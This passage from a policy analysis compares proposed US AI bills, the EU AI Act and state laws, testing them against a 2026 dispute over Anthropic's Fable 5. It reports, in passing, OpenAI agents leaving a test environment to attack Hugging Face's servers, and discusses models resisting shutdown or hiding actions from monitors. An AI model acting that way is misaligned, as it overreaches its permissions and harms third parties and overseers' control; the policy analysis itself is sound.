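Only the cryptographers had a formal appeal panel, and Wallerstein mentions no case that went to it. The panel may have encouraged the NSA to be reasonable, but two disputed papers are too few to tell. In the H5N1 case, the authors resubmitted revised papers to the same board and got a different answer. That is practical when the developer can repair a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but much less useful when the developer thinks the officials' objection was wrong.

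### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nobody can take back a published paper, so the NSA and the biosecurity board had to act before publication. Anthropic, by contrast, took Fable 5 offline within hours. Because a hosted model can be withdrawn, it needs less caution before release, provided someone monitors it for problems afterwards. Published weights are much more like the H5N1 papers, because nobody can take them back.

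AI companies also release models far more often than most companies buy a foreign competitor or apply for a telecoms licence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. A CFIUS review followed by a full investigation took up to 75 days, and the average Team Telecom review took more than four times as long as the gap between the two models.

Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so the field looks a little like cryptography around 1980, when a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. A small group can agree on a procedure quickly. But cryptographers were mostly colleagues, while AI developers are competitors, and one whose release is delayed can lose customers to another. AI developers also soon face the same officials again, unlike a company seeking approval for a single takeover.

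Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography arrangement would work in other fields, because the NSA understood the papers unusually well and few of them caused problems. The agency's expertise is useful for judging how well a model can hack, but much less so for judging whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

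## What a statute would change

A statute could give officials a clear power to halt a dangerous model and require them to give reasons, meet deadlines and answer to a judge. The main House bills differ widely in how far they do this, and at least one would barely have affected the dispute over Fable 5. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

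### The bills in the House

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. Industry, civil society and labour groups had opposed their earlier, much broader draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

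The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it the same day. Moran had already introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, which would require developers to report dangerous events but would not give anyone the power to stop a model.

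| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | Commerce Secretary chooses which models are covered |
| Finding needed | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | None, since there is no power to stop a model |
| Deadline | First order lapses within 45 days; a final order lasts 90 and is renewable | Orders have no expiry date | Developers report within 7 days |
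| Record | Written reasons for a final order; Congress gets every order within 3 days | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Leaders in Congress learn of urgent reports within 48 hours |
| Appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days; a court once the order is final | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days; appeals court | Hearing before a penalty |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day for breaking an order | $20 million a day for breaking an order | $2 million a day |
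| Last recorded status | In committee, September | Under consideration, mid-September | In committee, July |

The status entries come from LegiScan's pages on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The two shutdown powers differ most in their timing. Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act before any harm, whereas Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. A model that interferes with an order to shut it down, or hides its actions from a monitor, would qualify as an incident even if no one were injured.

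The Kill Switch Act excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the year's most serious break-in, because its agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Officials could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents left it. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may explain why the drafters did not address the case.

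The Incident Reporting Act would have been more useful there. It covers models that try to gain unauthorised access to systems, and near misses where only luck prevented harm. Its exception for tests is narrower, covering only behaviour the test was designed to produce. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the warning signs its staff saw in late May.

The bill bars officials from using a company's reports to regulate or punish it, in return for prompt reporting. Officials could still use a report to deal with the danger, and could punish the company on evidence they found independently. This is a sensible trade if the main problem is that the government learns about dangers too late, but it would make reports much less useful for deciding what rules a careless developer needs.

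### Bills about testing

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment, as PolicyRisk notes. A Senate bill that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced in February would also authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards.

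Under either bill, a Commerce Secretary could no longer close the office on their own authority. But the office's standards would remain voluntary, and developers could still decide whether to hand over an unreleased model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy program that developers of the largest models would have to join before release. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Testing would no longer depend on developers' consent, but requiring a test does not by itself require a model to pass it.

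### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to go further than either shutdown bill in one respect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but proposes five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

- developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
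- government agencies or independent organisations test models, and the government can block those it finds unsafe;
- outside evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's;
- developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor;
- safety standards rise with a model's abilities, and a company that misses them cannot go on.

The waiting period is the most original part, because it would also reach models that a company keeps for its own research. Anthropic is itself trying a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its trial tests whether such a wait is practical, but gives little idea of how burdensome 90 days would be.

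The outline leaves open much of what the bills specify, although it calls for a defined procedure before the government blocks a model. Anthropic had proposed a more specific framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a later draft bill linked to the company would have let courts halt a model for 45 days. Involving a judge at the start would be a stronger check than any in the House bills.

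### Laws already in force

The European Union already has powers that Congress is still debating. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve each model before its release.

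The Commission has moved slowly against OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October, after both companies had disclosed break-ins, it had reportedly asked them how they contained and tested their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission is not known to have fined either company or restricted any of their models.

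Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these tests, according to The Next Web. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that it was running a laboratory test and never meant its agents to leave the test environment. The Commission could answer that an attack on a real company's servers took place in real-world conditions.

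OpenAI has the better argument about the internal model that did most of the damage, because it never planned to release that model. Its argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and went on general sale the same week. If the companies win, Europe will have strong powers over products but few over the internal testing that caused the summer's worst incidents.

Two American states have narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model when they release it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72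 hours.

Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could publish an alarming assessment of its model and release the model the same day, as long as the assessment was honest and the developer had followed its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the current arrangement with federal rules, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as examples of state rules the bill is meant to displace. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. His version would protect the public better if Congress passed a weak law, but developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

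### The administration's opposition and the chances of a law

President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In September he had dismissed the industry's calls for rules, asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. His adviser David Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint about Amodei's plan in Axios, calling it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and protect them, though strict rules might do the first and mild rules the second.

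The November elections made a bill more likely but did not make a strong one likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Getting past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms might attract majorities that large. This is plausible because shutdown mechanisms already have sponsors from both parties and incident reporting has a Republican sponsor.

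### Objections to licensing and shutdown powers

An attacker could use a compulsory shutdown mechanism, and a hospital or bank that relied on a model might lose it when it was needed most. The danger is real, but companies that host models can already switch them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would order the company to act and would not have a switch of their own. They would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. The Act would be safer if it also set minimum security requirements for the mechanism, because the shutdown standards CISA would publish under it are voluntary.

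Officials could misuse the power too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy and none about the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The risk of misuse is a good reason to insist on written findings, expiry dates and appeals, but a weaker reason to reject legislation, since officials took Fable 5 offline in June without any of those safeguards.

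Le Pogam also shares Sacks's fear that large companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators might come from groups with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these concerns by requiring licensed auditors to be independent of the industry. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a new company would not face them until it was very large.

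The charge still has some force, because a lengthy approval process would burden a challenger more than an established company, and Anthropic would benefit from rules it already follows. But the present system also favors established companies, because leading developers commented on a framework that their smaller competitors cannot read. A published law would at least let those competitors see the rules and argue against them.

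The third objection is that law cannot keep up with AI. Amodei raised it himself in June, comparing Congress to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. The FRONTIER Act illustrates the problem because it defines frontier models by a threshold of computing power used in training. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law will not cover them.

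The other two bills would adapt better to changes in AI. CISA would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year, and under the Incident Reporting Act the Commerce Secretary could base coverage on what models can do. Rules about reasons, notice and appeals also go out of date much more slowly than technical thresholds. An official in 2030, for example, could still explain in writing why a model is dangerous.

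Trump has also argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of it. The loss could grow if each new model had to wait, although developers could still sell each model and do safety research with it during the wait.

Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to InfoCom. That would help only if the controls worked, and Chinese developers have other ways to catch up, including distillation and theft. A Chinese agency that stole a model's weights could gain more in a day than a rival would from a 90-day delay, so a law that made developers protect their weights might preserve more of the lead than it sacrificed. Competition with China is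 therefore a strong argument against long compulsory waits, but a weak one against incident reporting, security rules or short emergency orders.

### The June dispute under two of the bills

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security almost certainly could not have ordered Fable 5 offline on June 12, because there had been no covered incident. Nobody had died, the known damage was far below $100 million, and the model had not resisted its developer or pursued a goal of its own. But the bill does not limit other agencies' powers, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic the same export-control letter.

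The FRONTIER Act would have changed far more. The table assumes that Lutnick issued a first, "provisional" order under it on June 12.

| Step | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk that foreign military intelligence might get the models | Preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warning | 90 minutes, with the evidence given orally | Notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless Lutnick explained in writing why there was no time |
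| Conditions for ending the order | None reported | Written into the order |
| Congress | Members sent questions on June 18 | Committees receive the order by June 15 |
| Request to lift the order | No set procedure | Decision within 14 days |
| Hearing | None | Decision by July 12 if Anthropic applied at once |
| Latest end of the first order | None | July 27 |

Lutnick might have struggled to make the finding. The bill's definition covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could have shown that GPT-5.5 and other public models found the same flaws. Lutnick could have replied that the bill exempts only information available from a source other than an AI model. The wording is awkward enough to support either argument. But they would at least have been arguing about a published standard, and Lutnick would have had to show Anthropic the evidence at a hearing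 and prove it was adequate.

The procedure would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. If Anthropic had finished its new classifier and applied to have the order lifted on June 26, Lutnick could have taken until July 10 to answer, ten days longer than he took. A court could not have helped in the meantime, because the bill allows only constitutional challenges until an order becomes final. Legion Legaltech, the customer that sued in June, would have had no right to the hearing, which is for developers.

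Under the bill, the Secretary could keep a provisional order unpublished but would have to publish the reasons for lifting it, with sensitive details removed. Lutnick would therefore have had to tell the public what had changed since June 12. The government would also have found it harder to obtain open-ended promises about future models, because the bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once its stated conditions are met or the danger has passed.

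The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed it. But the Commerce Department could argue that the military-intelligence risk in Lutnick's letter was a different ground for restriction. To avoid that dispute, Congress would have to state whether the bill's safeguards also apply when officials use export controls to withdraw a model.
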